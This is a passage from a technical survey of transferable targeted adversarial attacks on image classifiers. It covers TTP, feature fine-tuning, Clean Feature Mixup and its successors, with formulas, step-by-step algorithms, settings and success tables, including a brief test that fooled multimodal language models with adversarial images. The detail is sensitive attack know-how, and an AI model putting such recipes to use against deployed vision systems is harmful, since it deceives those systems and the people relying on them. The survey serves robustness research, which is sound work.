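The training set has two parts, 50,000 source pictures and 1,300 pictures of the target class. At each update, the generator perturbs a batch of source pictures and clips the result to the budget. The surrogate then processes these images and a random batch of real target pictures, and softmax turns both results into probabilities. The loss compares the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$ are identical:

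$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The divergence isn't symmetric, so TTP adds it up in both directions. The first loss applies this sum to the perturbed pictures, and a second applies it to copies that have first been rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured. Each perturbed picture is compared with a different target picture every time, so the generator can't learn to match any one of them. It does best when its pictures produce something like an average response to the class, which avoids the Activation Attack's problem of relying on a single target picture.

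A third loss pushes the similarities between perturbed pictures toward those between real target pictures. In a batch, let $S^t_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of the surrogate's responses to target pictures $i$ and $j$, and $S^s_{ij}$ the similarity of its responses to perturbed picture $i$ and the perturbed, altered copy of picture $j$. Softmax turns each row of these two matrices into probabilities, and the loss again adds up the divergence in both directions. Because each real target picture is perfectly similar to itself, the loss falls when each perturbed picture is very similar to its own altered copy. It also falls when different perturbed pictures are about as similar to one another as real pictures of the class are.

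"On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations", which introduced TTP, argues that earlier attacks transfer poorly because they rely on the surrogate's class boundaries, and that matching distributions avoids this. The argument is weaker with an ordinary ImageNet surrogate, because the "features" in these losses are then the network's 1,000 outputs. Even so, TTP differs from cross-entropy. Suppose real pictures of fire trucks typically get a probability of 0.85 for "fire truck" and 0.08 for "ambulance". Cross-entropy pushes the first toward 1, while TTP tries to reproduce the whole pattern. TTP compares features in the narrower sense, rather than class outputs, only when the surrogate has learned from unlabelled pictures, and it then needs no class labels.

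FDA hardly transferred from VGG-19, but with that surrogate one version of TTP averaged 42.9% on ResNet-50, compared with 16.2% for the best earlier generator and 3.2% for Po+Trip. On a WideResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer, TTP reached 32.6%, about four times the best earlier generator's rate. Like M3D, TTP needs a separate generator for every target class.

### Generators for many classes

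*Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) proposes a generator that learns the target class from both labels and features, arguing that earlier attacks capture too little about the class. Other researchers wanted one generator for many classes, so they used a conditional generator, which takes the target class as a second input. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* notes that such a generator handles only a limited number of classes and that its attacks weaken as the number grows.

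The main question has become how to describe the target class to the generator. Most multi-class generators receive the label as a one-dimensional list of numbers. Hangyu Liu, Bo Peng and colleagues, who developed 2D-TGAF (2026), argue that this format loses fine visual detail and lets the generator overfit to features of one model. They attribute transfer to both the quality and the quantity of target-class features in the perturbation. Their method instead derives two-dimensional tensors from the label, which give the description a spatial layout like a picture's.

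AIM takes the information from an additional picture that guides the generator. Dual-Flow replaces the single-pass generator with flow models, which transform a picture gradually. CD-MTA (2025) uses the features of an example picture instead of a label, so an attacker can target classes that the generator wasn't trained on. A label-based generator can't do this because it hasn't learned what the labels for those classes mean. CD-MTA copies from a picture, as the earlier Activation Attack did, but uses a generator trained on many pictures.

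### Why untargeted feature attacks don't carry over

Some of the best-known feature attacks are untargeted. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) measures how much each feature in a middle layer supports the true class $o$, then weakens the features with the most support. The measure is the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the features, averaged over many randomly masked copies of the clean image. If $\bar\Delta^{x,o}$ is this average, the attack is

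$$\min_{x'} \; \sum \bar\Delta^{x,o} \cdot f_l(x')$$

The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) uses a more elaborate estimate of the features' contributions to the true label, calculated along a path from a blank image to the real one. Both methods are designed to remove evidence for the true class, but neither selects a class to replace it, so the victim model's label depends on the remaining features.

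An untargeted attack doesn't need information about any class. In FDA's first paper, Inkawhich and colleagues tried one that used none and only made the image's features as different as possible from the original ones. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, it did slightly better than all their other untargeted attacks.

Replacing the true class with the target in FIA's formula, and maximising instead of minimising, may not be enough to produce a good targeted attack, because the weights come from the clean image. A picture of a dog contains few features of a fire truck. Its gradients describe how the target logit would respond to a tiny change in the dog's features, and may be a poor guide to how it would respond to the much larger change the attack has to make. An attribution method also has little in such a picture to attribute to the target. The weights would be more informative if they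 came from a picture that already contains target-class features.

### Fine-tuning a finished adversarial image

A finished adversarial image is such a picture. Feature-space fine-tuning (FFT), which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from the result of an ordinary targeted attack and improves it for a few more steps. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* gives the procedure:

1. Run a base attack, such as the logit loss, for 160 steps, which gives $x'$.
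2. Mask $x'$ at random many times, compute the gradient of the target logit with respect to the features of a middle layer each time, and add up the results. After scaling, this gives $\bar\Delta^{x',t}$, the importance of each feature to the target class.
3. Do the same with the clean image and the logit of its original class, which gives $\bar\Delta^{x,o}$.
4. Subtract a fifth of the second from the first.
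5. Take ten more steps within the budget to increase the features that have positive weights and reduce those that have negative ones.

Starting from $x'$, the last step solves

$$\max_{x''} \; \sum \left(\bar\Delta^{x',t} - 0.2\,\bar\Delta^{x,o}\right) \cdot f_l(x'')$$

If a feature has an importance of 0.6 for the target class and 0.5 for the original class, its weight is 0.5, and the attack strengthens the feature. If the importances are 0.05 and 0.5, the weight is −0.05, and the attack weakens the feature. The random masks average out responses that depend on exact details of the image.

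The layer is the last one of the third block in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, almost exactly where FDA worked best. It is the last convolution of the fourth group in VGG-16, and Mixed_6b in Inception-v3.

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) had already introduced fine-tuning in a middle layer for untargeted attacks. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) takes the change in features caused by the base attack's finished perturbation, $f_l(x') - f_l(x)$, and pushes the features further in the same direction, without computing importance weights. If the base attack was targeted, this direction is at least partly toward the target class.

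The table gives targeted success rates in per cent, averaged over the twelve surrogate–victim pairs among ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. Runs without fine-tuning took 200 steps, compared with 170 for the fine-tuned runs. The last column shows results for a later refinement, averaging along fine-tuning (AaF).

| Base attack | No fine-tuning | ILA | FFT | AaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
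| Cross-entropy | 9.8 | 17.0 | 19.6 | 24.6 |
| Logit | 21.7 | 26.3 | 27.7 | 30.4 |
| Margin | 21.3 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 31.4 |
| Logit, suppressing other high-scoring labels | 23.3 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.2 |
| Self-Universality | 24.3 | 28.8 | 29.8 | 31.5 |

FFT raises success rates by 5 to 10 points overall, and the weakest base attack gains the most. The gains vary widely between model pairs. With the logit loss, FFT raised success from 42.6% to 56.7% for transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, but only from 61.9% to 64.1% for transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16.

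ILA achieves most of FFT's improvement. With the logit loss as the base, ILA gains 4.7 points and FFT gains 6.0. Weighting features by their importance to each class therefore seems to add little beyond the gain from moving the last steps to a middle layer. The weighting helps most when the surrogate is Inception-v3, where FFT beats ILA with almost every base attack and victim.

Fine-tuning can also reduce an attack's success. With a slightly robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, FFT lowered the logit attack's success from 78.6% to 76.0% and Self-Universality's from 79.9% to 75.8%. It still improved every base attack when the victim was Inception-v3 or VGG-16. The robust surrogate's features may already be so widely shared across models that ten more steps guided by one of its layers mostly add overfitting, though a drop on a single victim is weak evidence for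 this.

#### Averaging the last few images

AaF averages the images from its fine-tuning steps instead of using only the last one. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports that these images tend to circle the edge of a flat region of the loss, so their average should lie nearer its centre. After five warm-up steps, AaF gives each image 0.8 times the weight of the next. The average stays within the perturbation budget because every image in it lies within the same band around the original.

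AaF beats FFT by 2 to 5 points on average and recovers most of the loss with the robust surrogate. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from averaging, because AaF also masks whole patches instead of single pixels and blurs the importance weights, and the main comparison changes all three at once.

Fine-tuned attacks transfer nearly as well as generators. For ten target classes with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTP averaged 64.9% success on three victims, and the logit attack with AaF averaged 59.1%. Almost all of TTP's lead came from Inception-v3, where it reached 39.8% and the logit attack with AaF reached 23.2%. When the perturbation budget was halved to 8/255, TTP fell to 29.5% and the fine-tuned logit attack to 30.6%. A conditional generator for all ten classes fell from 51.5% to 6.3%. Generators tend to draw recognisable patterns of the target class, and a smaller budget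 leaves less room for them.

### What each method needs

The methods place very different demands on the attacker.

| Method | Pictures | Training before the attack | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Attack | One of the target class | None | Ten steps |
| FDA | The surrogate's training set, with labels | A small classifier for each class and layer | Ten steps |
| TTP | 50,000 of any kind and 1,300 of the target class | A generator for each class, for 20 passes through the source pictures | One pass |
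| Conditional generator | A large training set | One generator for several classes | One pass |
| FFT | None | None | 160 steps, masked copies to weigh the features, then ten steps |

TTP's source pictures can even be paintings, because they only need to give the generator something to perturb. FDA and TTP suit an attacker who has a few target classes and many images, since the same trained classifiers or generators can be reused across the images. For 1,000 classes, FDA needs 1,000 small classifiers per layer, and Inkawhich and colleagues trained these for one layer each of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. Training 1,000 generators for TTP would take far more compute.

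An attacker who has one pre-trained classifier and no data can use only FFT and related methods. With one image of the target class, the attacker can also use the Activation Attack, which barely improved on the plain momentum attack on ImageNet.

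## Mixing clean features into the surrogate's layers

Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) also works inside the surrogate, but it computes its loss on the output. The attacker raises the target class's logit while randomly blending features of unaltered images into the surrogate's layers. The perturbation has to produce the target class even though the blending removes part of its effect. Byun and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, attributed its success to competition, but their ablations support a simpler explanation about as well.

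### The argument for competition

Many combinations of features can lead a network to the same label. A network may recognise one fire truck by its ladder and another by its colour and wheels. A targeted attack needs only one combination that works on the surrogate, and Byun and colleagues suspect the attack keeps strengthening the few features it found in its early steps. If the victim model hardly responds to those features, the attack doesn't transfer.

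They therefore wanted to add two perturbations that compete with the attack, one toward a different wrong class and a "friendly" one toward the true class. If a competing perturbation suppresses the features that the attack relies on, the attack has to use others. An attack that uses more varied features is more likely to include some that the victim model responds to.

Optimising competing perturbations would take extra backward passes at every step, so CFM imitates their effect with stored features of clean images. An image's own clean features pull the surrogate's prediction back toward the true class, while features from another image pull it toward that image's class, much as an attack with a different target would.

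### The algorithm

1. Attach a mixing module to every fully connected layer, and to every convolution whose output grid has at most a sixteenth as many positions as the input image.
2. Pass a batch of clean images (20 in the main tests) through the surrogate once, and store the features at each module.
3. At each attack step, resize the current adversarial images with RDI and pass them through the surrogate. Each module is active with a probability of 0.1.
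4. In each active module, shuffle the stored features within the batch, so that each adversarial image is paired with a random clean image, possibly its own original.
5. Blend the two sets of features channel by channel, where a channel is the output of one filter at all positions.
6. Compute the gradient of the logit loss and take the usual signed step, with momentum and blurring.

The blend in step 5 is

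$$f' = (1-\alpha) \odot f + \alpha \odot f^c$$

where $f$ holds the adversarial image's features and $f^c$ the stored clean ones. Each channel has its own ratio in $\alpha$, drawn at random between 0 and 0.75 every time, and $\odot$ multiplies each channel by its ratio.

If a surrogate has 50 eligible layers, about five mix features in any one pass, and a different five do so in the next. Suppose a channel has the value 4 for the adversarial image and 1 for the clean one. At a mixing ratio of 0.5, the next layer receives 2.5, and the attack would have to raise the adversarial value to 7 to bring this back to 4. At the next step, the same channel may be left unmixed while others lose most of their strength, so relying on a single channel is risky.

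CFM doesn't mix clean features into the early layers because the features there are large and change a lot when the input image is resized. The stored features come from the original image, while the adversarial image has a new size and position at every step, so edges in the two sets of early features wouldn't line up. A small shift matters less in deeper layers because their grids are coarser. The modules also store features before the activation function, because the function would discard some of the information.

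Mixing clean features into all the eligible layers at once would disrupt the surrogate too much. Liang and colleagues later tried this in a method that adds small learned perturbations to CFM. The surrogate classified only 3.8% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 65.3% without the clean features, and the attack almost never succeeded.

Byun and colleagues tested nine combinations of the mixing probability $p$ and the largest ratio $\alpha_{\max}$. The table gives the average targeted success rate, in per cent, against ten victim models that are hard to fool, with a slightly robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

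| | $\alpha_{\max} = 0.5$ | $\alpha_{\max} = 0.75$ | $\alpha_{\max} = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.05$ | 52.5 | 57.2 | 60.4 |
| $p = 0.1$ | 58.0 | 61.9 | 60.1 |
| $p = 0.15$ | 60.5 | 58.9 | 50.3 |

Success depends mostly on the total amount of mixing, roughly the product of the two settings. It peaks when the product is 0.075 and falls on either side. Byun and colleagues conclude that CFM isn't very sensitive to its settings, which is true near the peak. But an attacker without access to the victims couldn't find the peak by measuring success on them, and the peak may be different for other data. On CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues used a mixing probability of 0.25.

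### Results on ImageNet

The main comparison used the same 300-step attack as the tests of older input transformations, with CFM added to RDI. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CFM averaged 74.6% on ten CNNs, compared with 69.2% for ODI, the best of the older methods. With Inception-v3, CFM averaged 39.2% and ODI 29.1%. These averages include the surrogate, which the next table leaves out.

| Surrogate | CNNs: RDI | CNNs: ODI | CNNs: CFM | Transformers: RDI | Transformers: ODI | Transformers: CFM |
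|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 5.7 | 20.4 | 21.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 28.8 | 52.4 | 62.8 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 16.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 4.9 | 21.7 | 32.9 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Slightly robust ResNet-50 | 64.7 | 69.8 | 78.4 | 29.1 | 42.7 | 50.7 |

On CNNs, CFM's lead over ODI is larger when the surrogate is poor. On transformers, the two methods are close unless the surrogate is slightly robust. With the ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ODI does better on three of the five transformers, including ViT, where CFM reaches only 4.3%. With the robust surrogate, CFM does better on all five and reaches 29.5% on ViT. Robust training narrows the gaps between the older methods, but CFM still adds 14 points to RDI on CNNs and 22 on transformers, so it must do something that robust training doesn't.

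The method also takes little computation. It needs one extra forward pass to store the features, and Byun and colleagues removed one of its 300 steps to compensate. CFM took 3.72 seconds per image, slightly longer than RDI and less than half as long as ODI.

However, CFM depends on resizing. The *Appendix for Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* tabulates results for many combinations against the same ten hard victims, five CNNs and five transformers. All the attacks in the table use momentum and blurred gradients.

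| Added to the basic attack | From ResNet-50 (%) | From the robust ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| RDI | 17.5 | 41.0 |
| CFM | 9.3 | 47.1 |
| RDI and CFM | 42.8 | 61.9 |
| RDI, CFM and variance tuning | 47.6 | 55.0 |
| RDI, CFM and SI | 53.0 | 61.0 |
| ODI and CFM | 46.0 | 53.0 |

With the ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CFM alone does worse than RDI alone, but combining them improves results by much more than the sum of their separate gains. This may be because CFM doesn't disturb the early layers, so without RDI's resizing, the attack can still exploit exact alignments between the image and the surrogate's first filters.

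Byun and colleagues say that adding other techniques improves CFM further, but this holds only for the ordinary surrogate, where SI adds about 10 points at five times the computation. With the robust surrogate, every combination in the appendix does worse than CFM with RDI. The attack may already face as much disturbance there as it can overcome, since increasing the mixing beyond the amount that worked best also lowered success.

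### Defended networks on CIFAR-10

Byun and colleagues also attacked ensembles of three small ResNets trained to resist transfer. One defence, DVERGE, trains the three networks to rely on different features, so a perturbation that affects only a few features should fail. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the targeted success rates on the DVERGE ensemble were 14.9% for RDI, 31.3% for variance tuning (the best older method) and 59.3% for CFM. On an ensemble trained with GAL, which makes the networks' gradients point in different directions, CFM raised the rate from 13.5% to 54.9%.

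The DVERGE result fits the claim that CFM makes perturbations use more varied features, but the size of the gain depends on the surrogate. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, CFM raised success on DVERGE from 9.9% to 45.1%. With Inception-v3, CFM raised it only from 5.0% to 8.3%, and variance tuning did slightly better at 9.4%. Averaged over nine target networks, including Inception-v3 itself, CFM reached 41.7% and variance tuning 48.0%, although variance tuning took about five times as long. The main paper reports only the ResNet-50 results, and the less favourable ones are in the appendix.

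### Mixing features or mixing pixels

Admix also mixes in other images, but at the input. The paper says that even the version of CFM that uses only an image's own clean features beats Admix by "more than 10%", with scores of 55.7% and 37.0%. The 37.0% is probably a mistake, because the appendix gives 45.5% for Admix with RDI on the same surrogate and victims, which fits a lead of just over 10 points. A score of 37.0% would also mean that Admix made RDI worse, since RDI alone reached 41.0%. With SI added, Admix reached 48.5%.

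Even with the higher figure, mixing features helps far more than mixing pixels. From the robust surrogate, Admix adds 4.5 points to RDI and CFM adds 20.9. From the ordinary ResNet-50, Admix adds 6.5 points and CFM adds 25.3. Admix also needs three gradients per step, while CFM needs one.

However, the two methods differ in more than where they mix. Admix adds a fifth of another image's pixel values and leaves the perturbation at full strength, whereas CFM replaces up to three quarters of a channel, which removes the same share of the perturbation's effect. CFM also varies which layers it disturbs from step to step. A fairer test would replace part of the adversarial image's pixels with another image's, using ratios that disrupt the surrogate about as much as CFM does.

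### Competition or useful noise

The ablation used the robust surrogate and the ten hard victims. The first row, taken from the appendix, gives the result without any mixing.

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| RDI without mixing | 41.0 |
| Only the image's own clean features (no shuffling) | 55.7 |
| Features of images under attack instead of clean ones | 59.2 |
| One ratio for all channels in a layer | 61.0 |
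| Full CFM | 61.9 |

A little algebra shows what the mixing does. Let $c$ be a channel's clean value and $d$ the change that the perturbation causes. If resizing is ignored, mixing in the image's own clean features gives

$$(1-\alpha)(c+d) + \alpha c = c + (1-\alpha)\,d$$

and mixing in another image's value $c'$ gives

$$(1-\alpha)(c+d) + \alpha c' = c + (1-\alpha)\,d + \alpha\,(c'-c)$$

Mixing in an image's own clean features therefore only weakens the perturbation's effect, by a random amount in each channel. Byun and colleagues describe this as a pull back toward the true class, but it could equally be called random variation in the attack's strength. It accounts for 14.7 of the 20.9 points that CFM gains. Mixing in features from other images adds the last term, a shift toward another image, and the remaining 6.2 points. Those points might be due to competition from other classes or to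 the greater variety of the disturbance.

The test without clean features is harder to reconcile with competition. In this version, CFM mixes in the current features of other images in the batch, each under attack toward its own target class. These are almost exactly the competing perturbations that Byun and colleagues first had in mind, aimed at different wrong classes, yet they worked slightly worse than clean features. Byun and colleagues conclude that clean features are important, but the version without them still kept 18.2 of the 20.9 points.

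Batch size also matters little. The average success rates for batches of 5, 10, 20 and 30 were 61.4%, 61.6%, 61.9% and 61.0%. An image receives its own features about a fifth of the time with a batch of five and about a thirtieth with a batch of 30, so the balance between its own features and those of other images seems unimportant within this range. Four other images also provide about as much useful interference as 29.

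Two similar methods have other explanations and don't need a competing class. *Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023) mixes in only the image's own clean features. It attributes the gain to more diverse features that barely change what the network recognises, and argues that unrelated features would make the gradients less stable. In Byun and colleagues' ablation, however, shuffling in unrelated images helped. *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability* (2024) also reports a large gain from mixing in the clean image's features, and a larger one from using its coarse and fine detail separately.

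RaPA doesn't use a competing class either, and it transferred better than CFM. CFM's images did survive Su and colleagues' pruning test better than those of other attacks, which fits the claim about varied features. But random weakening could also cause this, not only competition.

The published ablation doesn't directly test whether competition is necessary. Such a test would replace the clean features with random values of the same size and spread, which belong to no class. If success stayed near 62%, competition would be unnecessary. Liang and colleagues agree that the interference should oppose the attack, but object that clean features aren't chosen to do so.

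### Truncated feature mixing

Weng and colleagues proposed a change to CFM in 2024 that removes the dominant pattern from the clean features before mixing them in. They arrange a layer's features as a matrix $X$ with one row per channel and one column per position. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each made of one spatial map and one list of channel strengths. Truncated feature mixing (TFM) subtracts the largest:

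$$X' = X - s_1 u_1 v_1^T$$

$v_1$ is the spatial map, $u_1$ lists how strongly each channel shows it, and $s_1$ is its overall size. If all channels had the same map and differed only in strength, removing this pattern would leave nothing. Earlier research had found that this largest pattern contributes most to a network's prediction. Weng and colleagues reasoned that features without it would be less specific to the surrogate. TFM mixes features only in convolutional layers and otherwise uses CFM's settings.

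With the logit loss, the gains over CFM are mostly small. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, on the ten CNNs and on a second group of the robust ResNet-50 and the five transformers. The CNN average includes the surrogate when it is one of the ten.

| Surrogate | CNNs: CFM | CNNs: TFM | Second group: CFM | Second group: TFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.6 | 75.4 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
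| DenseNet-121 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 20.7 | 21.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| Slightly robust ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 58.7 | 60.4 |

The gain was larger on the defended CIFAR-10 ensembles. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rate rose from 59.3% to 69.9% on DVERGE and from 54.9% to 61.2% on GAL.

Truncation may not cause all of this. The printed mixing formula weights the adversarial features by $\alpha$ and the clean ones by $1-\alpha$, the reverse of CFM. If the code did the same, clean features would make up 62.5% of the blend on average instead of 37.5%, and the comparison would change the strength of the mixing as well as its content. This may only be a misprint, since Weng and colleagues say they follow CFM.

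They tested truncation more directly by varying how much of the largest pattern they removed or added, but only together with their normalised loss. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success on the CNNs followed the order they expected: 80.6% with the pattern removed, 79.6% with half of it removed and 77.7% with it doubled. With DenseNet-121, removing the pattern was still best of the three at 74.8%, but doubling it (73.8%) beat removing half (72.2%). On the second group of victims, doubling it was the best of the five versions they tried, at 25.7%.

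If the largest pattern carries most of the evidence for a clean image's class, removing it by truncation leaves a weaker competitor. According to Byun and colleagues' competition argument, the attack should then be less effective, but TFM did slightly better than CFM from all four surrogates.

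## Learned perturbations of the surrogate's features

CFM hinders an attack by mixing in features from clean images, which it picks at random. Liang and colleagues object that these features are not specific to the image under attack. CFM also relies on the mixing to raise the attacker's loss, but does not optimise the features to do so. Liang and colleagues expected feature perturbations computed to raise the loss to obstruct the attack better, so that the image would have to become more robust to overcome them. Their method, Feature Tuning Mixup (FTM), adds such perturbations to CFM.

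### The min-max problem

If $\Delta$ stands for perturbations added to the features at several layers, the attack becomes

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\Delta} \; L(x', t; \Delta)$$

The attacker changes the image to lower the loss for the target class, and changes the surrogate's features to raise the same loss. The feature perturbations aren't part of the finished image. With the logit loss, raising the loss means lowering the target's logit, however the other classes' logits change. The learned part of FTM therefore doesn't need a competing class, whereas Byun and colleagues had such competition in mind for CFM.

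Solving the inner problem properly would take several gradient steps on $\Delta$ for every step on the image. FTM takes one, and gets it from a backward pass that the attack needs anyway:

1. Choose the same deep layers as CFM, and start with a perturbation $\Delta_k$ of zero at each layer $k$.
2. Resize the current image with RDI and pass it through the surrogate. At every chosen layer, add the stored perturbation, scaled to 1% of the size of the features.
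3. Make each layer active with a probability of 0.1. In active layers, also mix in clean features as CFM does.
4. Run one backward pass, which gives the gradients for the image and for the active layers' perturbations.
5. Take the usual signed step on the image. Add each active layer's gradient to its perturbation, and carry the other perturbations over unchanged.

The scaling in step 2 is

$$\bar f_k = f_k + \beta\,\|f_k\|\,\frac{\Delta_k}{\|\Delta_k\| + c}$$

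where $\beta$ is 0.01 and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a layer's features have a norm of 100 (the square root of the sum of their squares), the perturbation has a norm of 1, however many gradients it has accumulated. Over 300 steps, each layer's perturbation receives about 30 updates.

A 1% change to the features can matter because it is in a direction that raises the loss. Suppose a layer has 1,024 channels on a 14×14 grid, or 200,704 values. If the loss were linear in these values, a random perturbation would typically change it by about 1/√200,704, or 1/448, as much as a perturbation of the same norm along the gradient.

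The printed formulas don't make clear how much the perturbations adapt. Each perturbation starts at zero, and the formula divides it by its own norm plus $c$. If the program differentiates through this division and $c$ is tiny, the first gradient will be enormous and all later ones negligible by comparison. Each perturbation would then keep nearly the same direction for the rest of the run. Taking the gradient with respect to the scaled perturbation would avoid this.

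Liang and colleagues also propose FTM-E, which makes several copies of the surrogate, perturbs each one independently and attacks them all as an ensemble. They used two copies in their main tests. The copies share the same weights, so the attacker needs no second model, but each step takes about twice as long.

### Results against CFM

CFM is a strong baseline. In a 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that it was clearly the most effective of the methods they classed as advanced objective functions, which include Po+Trip and FFT. Liang and colleagues used the same setup as the original CFM tests. The table gives average targeted success rates in per cent. The published CNN averages include the surrogate, so the table also gives averages without it.

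| Surrogate | Victims | CFM | FTM | FTM-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ten CNNs, including the surrogate | 74.6 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50 | The other nine CNNs | 72.0 | 75.1 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Five transformers | 21.8 | 26.7 | 29.8 |
| Inception-v3 | Ten CNNs, including the surrogate | 39.2 | 42.4 | 51.2 |
| Inception-v3 | The other nine CNNs | 32.9 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| Inception-v3 | Five transformers | 9.0 | 11.4 | 15.3 |

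With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CFM took 1.39 seconds per image, FTM 1.54 and FTM-E 2.92. On the same graphics card, SI took 5.95 seconds and variance tuning 7.16, and both had lower success rates.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FTM's gains come from the harder victim models. It raised success on Inception-v4 from 59.3% to 66.6%, but did slightly worse than CFM on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, where CFM already succeeded about nine times in ten. ViT remained difficult, at 5.9% with FTM and 6.8% with FTM-E. Adding LeViT, a transformer that begins with convolutions, as a second surrogate helped far more. FTM then reached 41.0% on ViT and FTM-E reached 51.5%, compared with 26.4% for CFM.

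Liang and colleagues also showed 100 images, made with FTM-E on a ViT surrogate, to four multimodal language models from 2024 and asked each model, yes or no, whether the picture was a photo of the target class. GPT-4o answered yes for 27 images, and Llama 3.2, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2-VL each answered yes for 43 to 47. These rates are hard to interpret without the answers for clean images, which Liang and colleagues don't report. A yes-or-no question is also easier for the attacker than an open one, because it names the target.

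### How much of the gain comes from learning

On the nine other CNNs, adding learned perturbations to CFM gains 3.1 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 3.8 with Inception-v3. The second copy adds 2.3 points with ResNet-50 but 9.5 with Inception-v3. The second copy therefore accounts for most of the largest average gain over CFM that Liang and colleagues highlight, which is 12 points on the ten CNNs with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

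Liang and colleagues tested whether more copies would help CFM as much as FTM, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. FTM did better than CFM at every number of copies, and two copies with FTM beat five with CFM. This is good evidence that learning adds something that repeated random mixing doesn't. But the second copy matters least with ResNet-50, so with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, two copies with CFM might come close to FTM-E.

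The benefit of learning depends heavily on the surrogate. The *Supplementary Material for Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* reports results with LeViT and ViT as surrogates. With LeViT, average success on seven CNNs rose from 31.0% with CFM to 46.1% with FTM and 54.2% with FTM-E, so most of the gain came from learning. With ViT, average success on ten CNNs was 17.4% for CFM, 18.5% for FTM and 21.7% for FTM-E, while ODI slightly outperformed FTM at 18.8%. On four other transformers, SI with RDI averaged 57.6% and FTM-E averaged 50.7%.

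With the ViT surrogate, a simple change to the input also improved transfer more than learning the perturbations did. When Liang and colleagues halved the pixel values for one of FTM-E's two copies, average success on the CNNs rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, with almost no extra time. The two copies probably gave more varied gradients because they received different inputs.

Liang and colleagues ran FTM with learned perturbations but without clean features, and concluded that the clean features are crucial to its performance. They also varied $\beta$ and found that results on five victims were stable below 0.02 but dropped substantially above 0.04. A useful further test would replace the learned perturbations with random ones of the same size, which should have almost no effect if the learned perturbations help because of their direction. FTM's advantage over CFM seems to depend on the attack's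 length. In Su and colleagues' much longer attacks from ResNet-50, FTM led CFM by only about one point on transformers, and RaPA beat both.

### Why mixing every layer fails

FTM fails when every chosen layer mixes in clean features, because the surrogate can no longer recognise images. The table shows how the surrogate's accuracy on clean images (%) falls as the probability that a layer is active rises.

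| Probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With clean features | 51.9 | 28.3 | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Learned perturbations only | 79.8 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 65.3 |

An active layer keeps 62.5% of the image's own features on average, so without shortcut connections, about 10% would remain after five such layers and under 1% after ten. ResNet's shortcuts let more through, but most of what reaches the output still comes from other images, so the gradient contains little information about how to change the image under attack.

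The learned perturbations do much less damage because each is only 1% as large as the features. Without clean features, FTM's success stayed fairly stable as the probability rose to 1, so the clean features cause the collapse, not the learning.

Even at the best setting, a probability of 0.1, the surrogate misclassifies nearly half of the clean images. An attack can evidently work well with a badly damaged surrogate, as long as the damage changes from step to step and leaves some of the image's own signal.

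### Untargeted gradients as the obstacle

Four months after FTM, *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient Competition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a different way to make the attack's optimization harder. Li, Wang and colleagues use a pair of linked networks to build an untargeted adversarial image alongside the targeted one. At each step, they apply the untargeted gradients to hinder the targeted perturbation. They call this inverse target gradient competition.

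The easiest way to move an image out of its true class seldom leads to the chosen target, so the untargeted gradient can conflict with the targeted one even though both move the image away from that class. This resembles the optimised competing perturbations that Byun and colleagues initially considered for CFM.

The second part of the method, spatial distance stretching, pulls the image into the target class's region of the surrogate's feature space and pushes it away from the closest regions of several other classes. Zeng and colleagues' loss, which suppresses high-scoring labels, has a similar aim but works on the logits.

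Li and colleagues claim that their combined method, ITDS, achieves average gains of 16.1 percentage points on CNNs and 21.4 on vision transformers over the best competition-based attacks. The *Appendix for Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* compares ITDS with CFM, Admix, and transformation attacks such as BSR, but not with FTM. The tests used 2,000 ImageNet images that every tested model classified correctly, with an average confidence above 90%.

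The appendix includes the results needed to check the claimed gains for attacks that also use DI. The table shows ITDS's gain over CFM in percentage points, averaged over seven CNNs and four transformers, excluding the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Gain on CNNs | Gain on transformers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1 | 14.7 |
| VGG-16 | 18.6 | 4.8 |
| MobileNet-v3 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| RegNet | 11.8 | 21.4 |
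| Average | 14.3 | 12.1 |

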